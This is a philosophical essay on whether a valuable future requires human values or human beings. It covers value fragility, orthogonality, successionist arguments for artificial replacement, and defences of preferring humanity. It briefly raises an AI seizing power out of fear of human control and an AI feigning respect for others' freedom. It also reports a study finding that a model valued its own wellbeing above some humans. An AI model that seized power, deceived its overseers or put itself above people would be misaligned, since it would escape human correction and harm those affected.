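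There is no direct evidence that such aliens exist. The estimates assume that our date of origin is typical of civilisations that might become grabby. Planets around small, long-lived stars may also be unsuitable for life. Hanson and colleagues call their model "plausibly over-simplified". *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion would be visible, since machines might spread without using enough energy for astronomers to detect. Seeing no aliens would then be weaker evidence that none are nearby, and we couldn't use it to estimate how fast they expand.

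Whether anyone would replace us changes the long-run cost of extinction. Let *V* be the value of the future that humans and their successors would otherwise have created, *q* the probability that someone else fills the gap, and *w* the value of what they would create as a fraction of *V*. The expected loss, apart from the deaths of everyone alive, is

*V*(1 − *qw*)

If nobody would replace us, the loss is all of *V*. If aliens certainly would, and their future would be just as good, the only long-run loss comes from the delay. If the chance of replacement is 90% but the replacements' future would be half as good, the loss is 55% of *V*. The value of *w* depends on whether good futures need human values, and we can't learn that from the timing of evolution.

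The delay would be fairly small by cosmic standards. If humans expanded as fast as the aliens, the two would meet roughly halfway, so without humans the aliens might take twice as long to reach Earth as they would have taken to meet us, or up to about 4 billion years. The longest-lived stars can last 20 trillion years. In the grabby aliens model, each civilisation eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our extinction would therefore mostly change who controlled our share, instead of leaving it empty.

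Extinction by AI could affect the distant future differently from extinction by other causes. If a pandemic killed everyone, the galaxies we might have settled would remain open to aliens. An AI that killed everyone and then spread through space could occupy those galaxies first and keep aliens out, so what happened there would depend on the AI's goals. If those goals were worthless and the aliens would have created something good, the AI would do far more long-run damage than the pandemic.

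## Whether a good future needs human values

If AIs or aliens occupied the galaxies that humans might have settled, the size of the loss would depend on what they did there, and therefore on what they wanted. According to the values claim, the result would be good only if values derived from human ones guided it, though an AI could hold those values.

The best-known defence of the claim is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argues that unless the future inherits human "morals and metamorals" reliably and in detail, it will contain almost nothing of worth. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to revise their morals, as when they decide that an old custom was unfair. He thinks a future that inherits these could lead to a galaxy of strange beings with goals he could never understand, and he would welcome that outcome, but he expects a future without them to be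 dull.

### From many possible goals to an empty future

Yudkowsky says a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and he doesn't set the argument out in steps. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. A good future has several ingredients, including conscious beings, enjoyment, variety and real achievements.
2. For some of these ingredients, losing just one would remove almost all the value.
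3. Valuable things rarely appear in large amounts unless something powerful wants them for their own sake.
4. A powerful mind whose values don't derive from human ones is very unlikely to want all the necessary ingredients.
5. So a future controlled by such a mind would very probably contain almost nothing of value.

The orthogonality thesis supports step 4. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor distinguishes Yudkowsky's weak and strong versions of it. The weak version is that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong version adds that making an intelligent agent with a particular goal is no harder than computing the goal itself. Both versions could be true even if every superintelligence that anyone built turned out to be kind, so step 4 also needs a claim about which goals AI developers are likely to produce.

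Yudkowsky bases that claim on how humans came to have their values, and boredom is his main example. Almost any agent has a reason to explore, because it might find something better. Someone new to a town, for example, tries several restaurants. If she cared only about the food, she would then eat at the best one nearly every night, but most people get tired of that. Yudkowsky thinks most possible maximisers would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat their best option forever. He argues that evolution happened to make us want novelty for its own sake, so we shouldn't expect other minds to want it too.

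Yudkowsky and Soares update the argument in *Losing the Future*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They apply it to gradient descent, the training method that adjusts an AI model in many small steps to improve its performance. They know of no law that makes gradient descent likely to produce minds that are conscious and want there to be more consciousness. If forced to make up a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence cares about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it cares about happy experiences lower still.

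The 2025 version is less confident than the original, which predicted a dull future "with very high probability". Yudkowsky and Soares write that they wouldn't be shocked if a future model came to value happiness by accident. But they don't think happiness alone would be enough for a good future. They would consider it a tragedy, compared with what the future could have been, if an AI filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure.

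### Why losing one value might lose everything

Yudkowsky supports step 2 with three imagined minds, each of which has all but one part of human value. A mind without boredom replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. A second wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they match reality, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it hasn't. The third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this third mind is possible, because he is still confused about consciousness.

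Whether leaving out one value ruins a future depends on how values combine. Suppose a future has two ingredients, happiness and variety, and an AI divides its resources between them in shares *h* and *v*, which add up to 1. If the value of the future is √*h* + √*v*, the best choice is an even split, worth about 1.41. An AI that ignores variety puts everything into happiness and gets 1, a loss of 29%. If the value is instead √(*hv*), an even split is still best and is worth 0.5, but the same mistake produces a future worth nothing.

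Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive to the extent that values combine in the second way. This is easiest to believe about consciousness, because a discovery seems to benefit nobody if nobody experiences anything. It is much less obvious about boredom. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good in itself, would consider endless repetition of the best experience an excellent future, and others might still think it much better than an empty galaxy. Yudkowsky claims only that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal.

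Adding a strange value may also do much less harm than leaving out a good one. *On the fragility of values* considers an AI that maximises W + U, where U measures everything that matters and W is some unrelated goal. If W always stays between zero and one unit, the AI's choice can be at most one unit of U worse than the best possible choice, because otherwise switching to the best choice would gain more than one unit of U and lose at most one unit of W. If a good future is worth thousands of units, that loss hardly matters. The essay concludes that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust once the definition is complete. A successor could therefore have some very odd desires without ruining the future.

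Step 3 is also open to doubt. A commenter on the same essay points out that people today produce a lot of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it, and consciousness might likewise be a by-product of advanced thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that it isn't, since Deep Blue played chess well without being conscious. They add that even if some deep kind of thought requires consciousness, an AI that wanted to make tiny titanium cubes would have little need for that kind of thought.

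By-products can also be bad. Pain guides the behaviour of many animals, and an AI indifferent to suffering might build workers that felt pain if such workers were efficient. That future would be worse than an empty one, a possibility the argument from fragility tends to leave out.

### How different is too different?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the 2024 essays on otherness and control, states the fragility of value in a more general form. In Carlsmith's version, if two agents have slightly different values and one shapes the future by optimising very hard for its own, the other will find the result nearly worthless. The claim isn't specific to humans and AIs, so if it is true, it could also apply between two people, since no two people have exactly the same values.

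Differences in values among people complicate the claim that a good future needs human values. If even small differences would ruin the future, "human values" is too loose a standard, and most people should fear a future their neighbours designed. If small differences between people are tolerable, some differences between people and AIs may be too. A defender could reply that people would agree after enough reflection, while AIs would reach different values. But that is a separate claim, and moral philosophers have long reflected without agreeing.

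Another possible reply is that people rarely optimise very hard. They compromise, get satisfied and mostly leave each other alone. But an AI might have these traits too. Carlsmith points out that imagining an AI that wants paperclips makes fragility look more certain than it is, because paperclips are very far from anything people want. An AI that tried to be helpful and honest, but had slightly wrong ideas of both, might behave well unless it pushed those ideas to extremes. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* also suggests that many people expect little value from unaligned AIs because they picture a paperclip maximiser. It bases this partly on a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence about why people hold the view and doesn't show what AIs will want.

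On this approach, an unlike mind wouldn't need to share all our values to be trusted. It might be enough for the mind to value other beings' freedom as an end in itself, or to be satisfied with a small share of resources. Trust also has to be mutual. If an AI expects humans to optimise the future entirely for themselves, fragility gives it a reason to fear human control and perhaps to seize power first. Carlsmith suggests that credible commitments to kindness and to sharing power could reduce this danger. But respect for others' freedom might not survive a superintelligence's reflection, and a mind that only pretended to have it would be hard to detect.

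### Would a superintelligence keep its goals?

Step 4 would be weaker if intelligence changed an agent's goals. The philosopher Nick Land thinks it does. He starts from a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he can foresee that he would then kill people. Land replaces it with a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't predict without taking it. Wanting to take this pill is an example of what Land calls the "will-to-think". He argues that people who refuse it must trust something more than intelligence, and can't defend this by reasoning without relying on the intelligence they distrust.

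Land reaches his conclusion too quickly. A mother who refused the pill because it might stop her loving her children would be using her reason to protect something she cares about, which doesn't commit her to distrusting reason in general. But Land also argues from evolution. He says that everything creatures now want for its own sake began as a means to something else, and that intelligence is the means that improves all other means, so he expects intelligence to become the final goal.

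*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* develops this into a prediction about competition between AIs. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist but doubts that one would win. Such an AI would have to keep a clear idea of what a paperclip was while its understanding of physics changed completely, and resist improvements that threatened its goal. Rivals that wanted greater intelligence for its own sake wouldn't have to do either. The essay grants that an AI with a stupid goal might win early and prevent further competition, but argues that keeping control would take a lot of thought. A commenter objects that simple agents that copy themselves quickly might beat sophisticated ones, as ants succeed without being clever.

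Even if Land is right about where competition leads, the result wouldn't necessarily be good. The essay says that love for humans doesn't follow from its argument. It also says that people mistake a universe without humans at its centre for one without value, when other kinds of brains might steer towards understanding and beauty. But the argument from selection gives us reason to expect only that AIs will pursue more intelligence. If nobody enjoyed what that intelligence produced, the future would be much like Yudkowsky's case of discoveries without anyone to appreciate them.

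Taylor takes a position between Land and Yudkowsky. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she rejects both the idea that goals converge as intelligence increases and the strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that goals are independent of intelligence. One reason is that agents have to express their goals in terms of what they think exists. Someone who values free will may no longer be sure what she wants after learning physics, and a more intelligent agent would go through many such changes. Another is that people who think more about ethics notice inconsistencies in their values and tend to change them. This makes it hard to divide a mind into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed.

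In a review of Land's writing, Taylor says his idea of will-to-think refutes the casual assumption that people already have complete values and need intelligence only to carry them out. Most people have no settled view about how to arrange computers across a galaxy, and they could form one only by thinking more. But she doesn't think Land has ruled out a superintelligence with a fixed goal. She also suggests a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would agree on what to do for perhaps millions of years. Both would gather energy, turn much of the Earth into computers and send out probes, and they would disagree only later about what all this was for.

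If Taylor is right, an AI's goals would change as it learned, but the goals it ended up with would still depend on the ones it started with. The values claim would then mostly hold, because most of the future comes after the stage at which all the AIs agree. Copying human values into a machine as they are now would not be enough to protect them, since they would need further thought before they applied to most of what the machine would do.

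### What an AI could discover for itself

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that an agent 100,000 times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann might figure out that some things, such as making endless paperclips, aren't worth doing. This assumes that there are facts about what is worth doing. Whether there are is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true.

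| What makes a future good | Would an AI without human values find it? | Does a good future need human values? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective facts that move any good reasoner | Yes, if it reasons well enough | No |
| Objective facts that a reasoner can know without caring | It might know them and ignore them | Not necessarily, but something has to make the AI care |
| What humans would want after careful reflection | Only by studying humans, or by luck | Almost certainly |
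| What each agent would want after careful reflection | It would find its own answer | Yes by our standard, no by the AI's |

The existence of objective values wouldn't by itself refute the values claim, because an AI would also have to act on them. An AI might know what is good without wanting to do it, just as a person can know exactly what a religion requires without wanting to follow it. Bostrom similarly says that even a very intelligent agent could pursue anything if it had a strong enough standing desire to do so. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* replies that developers can't simply program such a desire into an AI. That is a fair point about how people build AIs, but training might still produce an overriding desire that nobody intended.

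If human attitudes determine what is good, the values claim becomes very plausible, though not quite true by definition. Another mind that wasn't guided by human attitudes might still, by chance, create a future that is good by human standards. Yudkowsky says that any criterion for improving on human morals is found only in human brains. Even if this is true today, it doesn't show that another species couldn't evolve a similar criterion.

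Since nobody knows which metaethical view is correct, AI developers can try to make their systems behave well whichever one is. In its written guidance for Claude, for example, Anthropic hopes that Claude will be good according to a true ethics that binds all rational agents, if there is one. If not, Claude should follow whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions developed in ways people endorsed. If there is no such consensus, it should follow the ideals in the document, including honesty and care for everyone affected. Both fallbacks rely on human values, and even if there is a true ethics, people have to make the AI want to be good.

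### Choosing a successor

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He thought "which AIs are good successors?" might be the most important question in moral philosophy at the time. He was responding to people who feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. They accept that a paperclip maximiser would be a bad successor, but don't think anyone will build one.

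Christiano considered a deliberately implausible plan. People would simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, test whether it was kind, and then give it control of the real world. The test would include whether it would be as generous to a civilisation in its own power. He finds the golden rule compelling, and this plan would reward civilisations that follow it.

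A successor like that would be a counterexample to the values claim, because its values would resemble ours but would have evolved separately. But the case doesn't show that any AI would be an acceptable successor, because people would choose this one by testing it against a human idea of kindness, and would reject the civilisations that failed. The test might be extremely difficult, since we know very little about how alien societies work and the simulated beings might realise that someone was watching them.

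Christiano also thinks that a successor's preferences matter far more than whether it is conscious. He doubts that much good would result if an AI pursued something we don't value that happened to involve pleasant experiences, because nobody would be trying to produce those experiences. On this view, discovering that AIs were conscious would give us reasons to treat them well but wouldn't show that they were good successors. Discovering that they weren't conscious would be more decisive evidence against them as successors, at least for anyone who thinks a future without experience has no value.

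Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, wrote *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He worries more about keeping present human values than about losing them. He points out that nearly every past society committed terrible moral errors, such as slavery or torture, and says it would be suspicious if ours were the first that didn't. An AI that locked in our current beliefs would preserve our errors too. He would rather have AIs that study moral questions carefully and change their minds when they find good arguments.

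He distinguishes three kinds of world. An "optimal world" follows the right values, a "compromise world" balances reasonable moral views, and in an "unguided world", like today's, nobody aims at either. He guesses that a compromise world would have less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than 10% of the value of a compromise world. If so, an unguided world would have less than 1% of the value of an optimal one.

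The guesses depend on how easily moral mistakes destroy value. Value can be fragile in this way even when the disagreement is between two human theories of ethics. According to totalism, a population is better if it contains more total welfare. According to critical-level theories, adding a happy life improves things only if that life's welfare is above some threshold. If an AI followed totalism and created an enormous number of barely happy people, a critical-level theorist might think the result was worse than nothing.

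Bentham's Bulldog opposes keeping present values, but he still relies heavily on human ones. If there are no moral facts, he wants the AIs to act like a parliament in which each moral theory gets seats according to how many people would accept it after ideal reflection. The AIs would then work entirely from human values. If there are moral facts, people would still have to build AIs that wanted to find and follow them, and he says it would be extremely bad to give control to AIs with alien values. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore smaller than it looks, because Yudkowsky's metamorals also allow people to improve on their present morals.

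The main difficulty is knowing when an AI is good at ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking philosophers whether AIs reason better than the best humans, and building tests of philosophical ability. But philosophers disagree about the answers, so a test could measure how well an AI argued but not whether its conclusions were true. If an AI reached a repugnant conclusion, people would have no independent way to tell whether it had discovered something or gone wrong.

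### What current models seem to value

Bentham's Bulldog writes that AIs are already "nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people". He doesn't cite a measurement, and friendly answers aren't the same as good values. In their 2025 paper *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure language models' preferences. They described many possible outcomes and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then looked for a set of scores, or utilities, that would explain its choices.

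A set of scores fitted larger models' answers better than smaller models' answers, which suggests that preferences become more consistent as models become more capable. The scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued people's lives differently depending on their country and valued its own wellbeing above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences by training it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly.

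These results are difficult to interpret because a model that has to choose between two lives can't answer that they matter equally, so small accidents of wording or training may look like a moral ranking. Consistent scores describe the model's answers but don't show that it has a goal and would act on it. To find out, researchers would need to test whether the same preferences appeared when the model could decline to choose, when the question was worded differently, and when the model was carrying out a task with real consequences.

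Because current models learn from human text, even reliable measurements of their values would test only part of Yudkowsky's argument. Good values would be encouraging, since they would show that training can pass on human values, but they would also be consistent with the values claim. If the values turned out to be strange, that would support his fear that this process can easily go wrong.

For the dispute with Land, it would be more useful to watch whether a model's goals change as it becomes more capable. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* says its case would be weaker if models kept their literal training targets through major changes in how they understood the world, or if self-modifying systems protected whatever goals they had inherited.

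### Better odds without being essential

People can have strong reasons to keep human values even if those values aren't essential. Suppose a future guided by human values has a 0.4 chance of being good, and a future guided by AIs with other values has a 0.1 chance. Human values aren't essential in this case, because a good future is possible without them. But if all good futures are equally valuable and any other future is worth nothing, replacing human values loses three-quarters of the expected value.

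The figure of 0.1 could come from uncertainty about metaethics. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that objective values exist and would motivate any good reasoner. She might give AIs a 90% chance of creating a good future if such values exist and a 1% chance otherwise. Her overall estimate is then (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.1. If her estimate for human guidance stays at 0.4 either way, she would have to be about 44% confident in such values to rate AI successors and human guidance equally. Many disagreements about AI successors may be disagreements about how likely such values are.

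Counting terrible futures can change the comparison. Bentham's Bulldog fears that humans might spread factory farming across the galaxy or ignore the suffering of digital minds. Suppose human guidance also had a 0.3 chance of producing a future as bad as the good one would be good. Its expected value would fall to 0.1*V*, the same as that of AI guidance if AI guidance never led to anything worse than an empty universe. But AIs that were indifferent to suffering might produce terrible futures too, so the comparison needs a similar estimate for them.

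Besides present human values and alien ones, there is also a third option, AIs that begin with human values and improve them through careful reflection. If such AIs had a 0.6 chance of creating a good future, insisting on present human values would lose a third of the expected value. Choosing these AIs would mean giving up some of what people now believe, but their starting values would still have come from people.

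## Whether a good future needs human beings

Suppose AIs start with human values, improve them through careful thought, and build a civilisation of happy, conscious beings who form friendships, make art and do science. Suppose also that the last human dies peacefully in old age. According to the presence claim, this future would still lack something irreplaceable. Philosophers who defend the claim disagree about what it is, and some of their opponents think the AIs' future would be better than ours.

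### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that the "good and decent thing" for humanity to do would be to die out and leave the Earth's resources to artificial beings with better lives. His argument has four premises:

1. People will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity.
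2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and unfulfillable desires, which we have because evolution selected for survival rather than wellbeing.
3. If people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
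4. Land, energy and effort are limited, and they would do more good if they sustained artificial lives instead of human ones.

Shiller assumes the first two premises and mostly defends the third. Most people think it would be wrong to get rich by ruining the climate for later generations. A polluter might answer that different people would have existed under a different policy, so the people in the hotter world owe their lives to his pollution. If we reject this excuse, we seem to be judging policies by how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller argues that it is then hard to explain why we must not make the future worse but have no reason to make it better. He adds that most large policies do some harm in the distant future, so hardly any policy would be permissible if benefits to future people couldn't make up for harms.

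He imagines each generation having fewer children until no humans are left, with artificial descendants to keep the last ones company. He rules out force and suicide. He doesn't say that people have a duty to do this, and he accepts that they may have a right to choose what kind of children to have.

Shiller also answers three objections. Overcoming obstacles may make a life better, but evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery, and designers could give AIs whatever amount was best for them. Humans might improve themselves instead, but our bodies weren't designed to be easy to fix, and even a perfected human would need a lot of food and space. The third objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could vary much more than we do, and that if the human species is worth preserving, "a token number of human beings" would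 be enough.

This last reply weakens Shiller's own conclusion. If a small human population uses almost no resources, the fourth premise supports having fewer humans, but not extinction. His argument is strongest if humans and AIs have to share a single planet. If the successors settled our galaxy, which has at least 100 billion stars, they could leave the whole solar system to humans and give up only one star.

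The third premise also applies only if present people would lose little. Shiller thinks they would, because the last generations could live in comfort. But comfort may not be enough if people need other humans to come after them for their own lives to go well.

Shiller suggests that sceptics could treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. He finds it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious. But he warns that people who rely on this doubt haven't answered the moral question, and might have to accept replacement if scientists resolved the doubt.

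### Worthy successors

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace humanity. In September 2025 he organised an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he described consciousness as a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that carries it for now. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further and create kinds of value we can't imagine, we should let it.

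If consciousness is precious because it is rare, we have a reason to create more conscious beings, but not to let the existing ones disappear. Faggella's conclusion also depends on the assumption that humans would hinder AIs, perhaps by using resources the AIs need or by keeping them under control.

People at the symposium disagreed about what should happen to humans. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should remain a tool. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, although he expected only a select group to do so. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. But whether AIs could replace us depends on what they are like rather than on the text they learned from, since a library also preserves human text and nobody thinks it could replace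 its readers.

Vox calls the movement highly influential, partly because staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the event. Their attendance shows they were interested, but not that they agreed. The reporter could name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't check how common the more extreme views were.

### Successors as insurance

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça want AI successors for a different reason. They regard human extinction as a tragedy and propose creating them in case something like runaway climate change or a pandemic kills everyone.

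Alexandre Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, replies that the effort of creating successors might be better spent on preventing extinction. Successors would also be unreliable insurance against an extinction caused by AI. A rogue superintelligence might stop their creation, since they would need computing power that it could use. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of friendly AIs could hold it back. Erler answers that a network able to protect our successors from a rogue AI should also be able to protect us.

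He still thinks it might be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case. Whether prevention or insurance is better depends on how good the successors' future would be. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct, and we can fund only one project. Prevention would reduce the risk to 9%. Insurance would leave the risk at 10% but create a 20% chance that good successors would follow an extinction. Prevention then saves 1% of the expected value of the future. Insurance saves 2% times *w*, the value of the successors' future as a fraction of the value of ours. Insurance does better if *w* is more than a half, although this threshold rises once we count the deaths of everyone alive, which insurance doesn't prevent.

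A person who thinks humans are irreplaceable could therefore still want the insurance, just as people insure paintings that no payment could replace. She only has to think a future with good successors is better than an empty one.

Erler doubts that unconscious successors would make the future much better. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow for successors that carry on our memories, beliefs and desires without having any experiences. According to some theories of personal identity, we might even survive as such beings. But Erler thinks few people would choose extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking, even if they became brilliant pianists or finished an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He thinks the successors' world would be much more clearly valuable if they were conscious and had inherited our better qualities.

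### Would artificial heirs be enough?

Shiller assumes that dying out would do little harm to the last humans. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to doubt this, based on two thought experiments that John Danaher describes in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. In one, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that a catastrophe will destroy all human life 30 days after you die. In the other, everyone has become infertile. Nobody will die early, but there will be no more children.

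Scheffler thinks that either discovery would cause despair and make many activities seem much less worthwhile. Searching for a cure for cancer, for example, might seem less worthwhile if soon nobody would be left to need it. The infertility case is especially useful because nobody we love would die early, so early deaths can't explain the despair. Scheffler concludes that much of what we value now depends on other people, even strangers, living after us.

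The argument relies on our reactions to these cases, and Danaher admits that people who react differently are unlikely to accept it. We could also be wrong about how we would react, since people often adapt to terrible news. But some people who favor extinction also expect the last generation to suffer. According to Torres, David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if humanity ceased to exist, believes the last people's lives could be so miserable that creating some new people might be justified.

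Scheffler wrote about human heirs, and Danaher argues that artificial ones could do just as well. Danaher points out that people in the infertility case despair about strangers as well as their own families, so a genetic connection can't be what matters most. He suggests that we want later generations to think somewhat as we do, share some of our values and continue our projects. AIs could do all this, and they might even be better heirs, because they would be less vulnerable to disease and could pursue knowledge or art beyond human ability.

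Whether they would be enough depends on the project:

| What someone hopes will continue | Would AI heirs be enough? |
|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Probably, if they care about mathematics |
| Finding a cure for cancer | No, if nobody can get cancer any more |
| A tradition of dance | Perhaps, if they have bodies and enjoy dancing |
| A family line | Only for someone who would accept an AI as family |
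| Reducing suffering | Yes, if anyone is left who can suffer and the AIs want to help |

The cancer example is awkward for Danaher because he wants AI heirs to be free of human diseases. The more robust they are, the less use they have for work that matters to us because we are fragile. But the scientist might be delighted that cancer no longer existed, whatever the reason. She would lose her role in ending it, but her goal would be achieved.

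Danaher is less convincing about consciousness. He says we can only infer other people's consciousness from their behaviour and their likeness to ourselves, so we should judge artificial offspring the same way. But other people also have brains like ours. An AI could have learned to talk about feelings from human writing, so its behaviour is weaker evidence that it has them.

Even if no AI could be an adequate heir, Scheffler's argument wouldn't establish the presence claim, because it concerns what people alive now need for their lives to be meaningful. Danaher says explicitly that later generations matter in his argument because of how their existence affects us. A future without humans might therefore be a great loss to the last humans but no loss to the AIs who came afterwards. If people gradually came to see AIs as their heirs, even the last humans might lose little.

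### Keeping what we already have

The philosopher Johann Frick supports the presence claim more directly. In a 2017 paper, he argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to help humanity continue. His view gives us a reason to keep humanity itself, whereas many people who worry about extinction want there to be as many happy lives as possible, which happy AIs could provide. Andreas Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* groups Frick with philosophers who emphasise conserving valuable things that already exist.

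We often value things in this way. Most people would object if a museum proposed to burn a Rembrandt and replace it with a slightly better painting. They might agree that the new painting was better and still think something had been lost. Similarly, someone could accept that artificial lives would be happier than ours without agreeing that they would make up for the end of humanity.

Exactly what we should preserve is less clear. *‘Humanity’* describes a case from the end of Frick's paper, in which the human species survives but each generation starts from scratch, without knowing that earlier ones existed. Frick says that in this case "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". If so, much of humanity's value lies in its shared history and culture. AIs who remembered us and built on our work could preserve more of that value than humans who knew nothing of earlier generations.

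The case shows that human bodies aren't enough, but they could still be necessary. A Rembrandt needs both the original canvas and the picture on it, and Frick's defenders might say that humanity likewise needs both human beings and a continuing history.

Frick's view leaves open how much weight this reason should get. Other needs can outweigh preservation, as when people demolish a fine old building to make room for a hospital. Shiller's suggestion of keeping a few human communities might satisfy Frick, since preserving something valuable doesn't require making more of it. And if AIs built a valuable civilisation, there would be the same kind of reason to preserve it. Frick's argument is therefore a good reason not to let humanity disappear, but a weak one for giving most of the future to humans.

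### Is it speciesist to prefer humans?

Shiller suspects that people who want humanity to continue are biased towards their own species, much as others are biased towards their own race or sex. Bernard Williams answered this kind of charge in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He said his critics make a deep mistake that involves trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe" (quoted in University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*).

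*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) explains Williams's argument. Williams agrees that humans have no special importance from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view, but he holds that human beings matter more to us. Critics who call this a prejudice usually say that we should care instead about qualities such as rationality or the capacity to suffer. Williams asks why those qualities matter. If they matter because they matter to us, then being human matters for the same reason. If the critics answer that a world with more rational beings is simply better, they too are relying on a kind of cosmic importance.

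Some critics appeal to an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering impartially. Williams thinks such an observer would find the experience unbearable and want to destroy the planet. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer object that Williams's observer cares only about suffering. They have a point, since an observer who also felt everyone's happiness might want life to continue. But Williams could still ask why we should see things as this observer does.

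Williams also imagines that aliens who are wiser and better than us conclude that removing us would improve the universe. He suspects that his critics would have to help the aliens. According to Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" He compares siding with humans to a group's loyalty to its own culture when another group tries to absorb it.

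One objection to that comparison is that racists appeal to group loyalty too. Williams says that racists tend to justify themselves with claims about intelligence or character, which turn out to be false, while people who favour humans mostly offer no further reason and treat "it's a human being" as a reason in itself.

Savulescu replies that a racist could do the same, making no false claims about other races and just saying that he cares about his own. His racism would still be wrong, so the difference that Williams describes can't be what makes it acceptable to favour humans. Grau defends Williams by saying that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that Williams admits the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. This is a fair reading, but it doesn't answer the charge that favouring humans is a prejudice.

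Williams mentions another difference that seems more important. Oppressed people can demand to know why others treat them worse, but animals never will. This might help to explain why racism is worse than favouring humans over insects. But it doesn't help to defend favouring humans over AI successors, who could ask for a justification as clearly as any human. Williams's defence is therefore weaker for AI than for animals.

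A better response to the comparison with racism is to limit what loyalty allows. Parents may spend their savings on their own child rather than a stranger's, but they may not steal from the stranger's child. Similarly, humans might be entitled to continue their way of life without being entitled to enslave or torment conscious AIs. Racism is terrible largely because it leads people to harm others or deny them their rights. Refusing to die out for someone else's benefit does neither, at least while there is room for both humans and AIs.

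In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander asks whether a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out Native Americans would have been racist, and says that this would be a very strange way to use the word. But his example concerns killing, which would violate anyone's rights, so it doesn't show whether people may prefer human children if AIs arrive peacefully and without violating anyone's rights.

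### Preferring humans without calling them irreplaceable

Some people reject successionism out of partiality. They wouldn't want anyone to sterilise their family so that kinder and cleverer strangers could take its place, and they feel the same about humanity. They don't need to argue that a valuable future requires biological humans, and may admit that this would be hard to defend. They can also welcome gradual change, provided each generation approves of it and has descendants in the next.

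Alexander's view differs because his conditions concern what the successors are like, such as whether they are conscious, are individuals and take an interest in art. He doesn't assume that clever machines will meet them. Consciousness might occur in only a few kinds of information processing, millions of copies of one model might be more like a hive mind than a nation, and music may exist only because of quirks of the human brain.

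Alexander would be most willing to accept an AI civilisation that met all these conditions and had no wish to replace us by force, though he says he still feels some resistance. No improvement in the AIs would satisfy someone who simply prefers humans. Both would oppose many of the same projects today, since nobody has shown that any AI meets Alexander's conditions, but better evidence about AI could change only Alexander's mind.

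Partiality has limits as an argument. Biology also gives people a desire for revenge, so a preference isn't good just because it comes naturally. Someone with no special attachment to humanity has no reason to favour it. And if humans may favour themselves because they are human, conscious AIs could use the same argument to favour their own kind.

The claim that humans may prefer themselves is different from the claim that humans are irreplaceable. The first means that people do nothing wrong by wanting humanity to continue, even if something else would be better. The second means that a future without humans would lack something, whatever anyone preferred. Williams supports the first claim, but his argument makes the second difficult to defend. If things matter only to particular beings, a world of contented AIs need not lack anything, because nobody would be left for whom something was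 missing. Vox answers the successionists by saying that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us", but this has the same problem, because AIs could be valuable to themselves.

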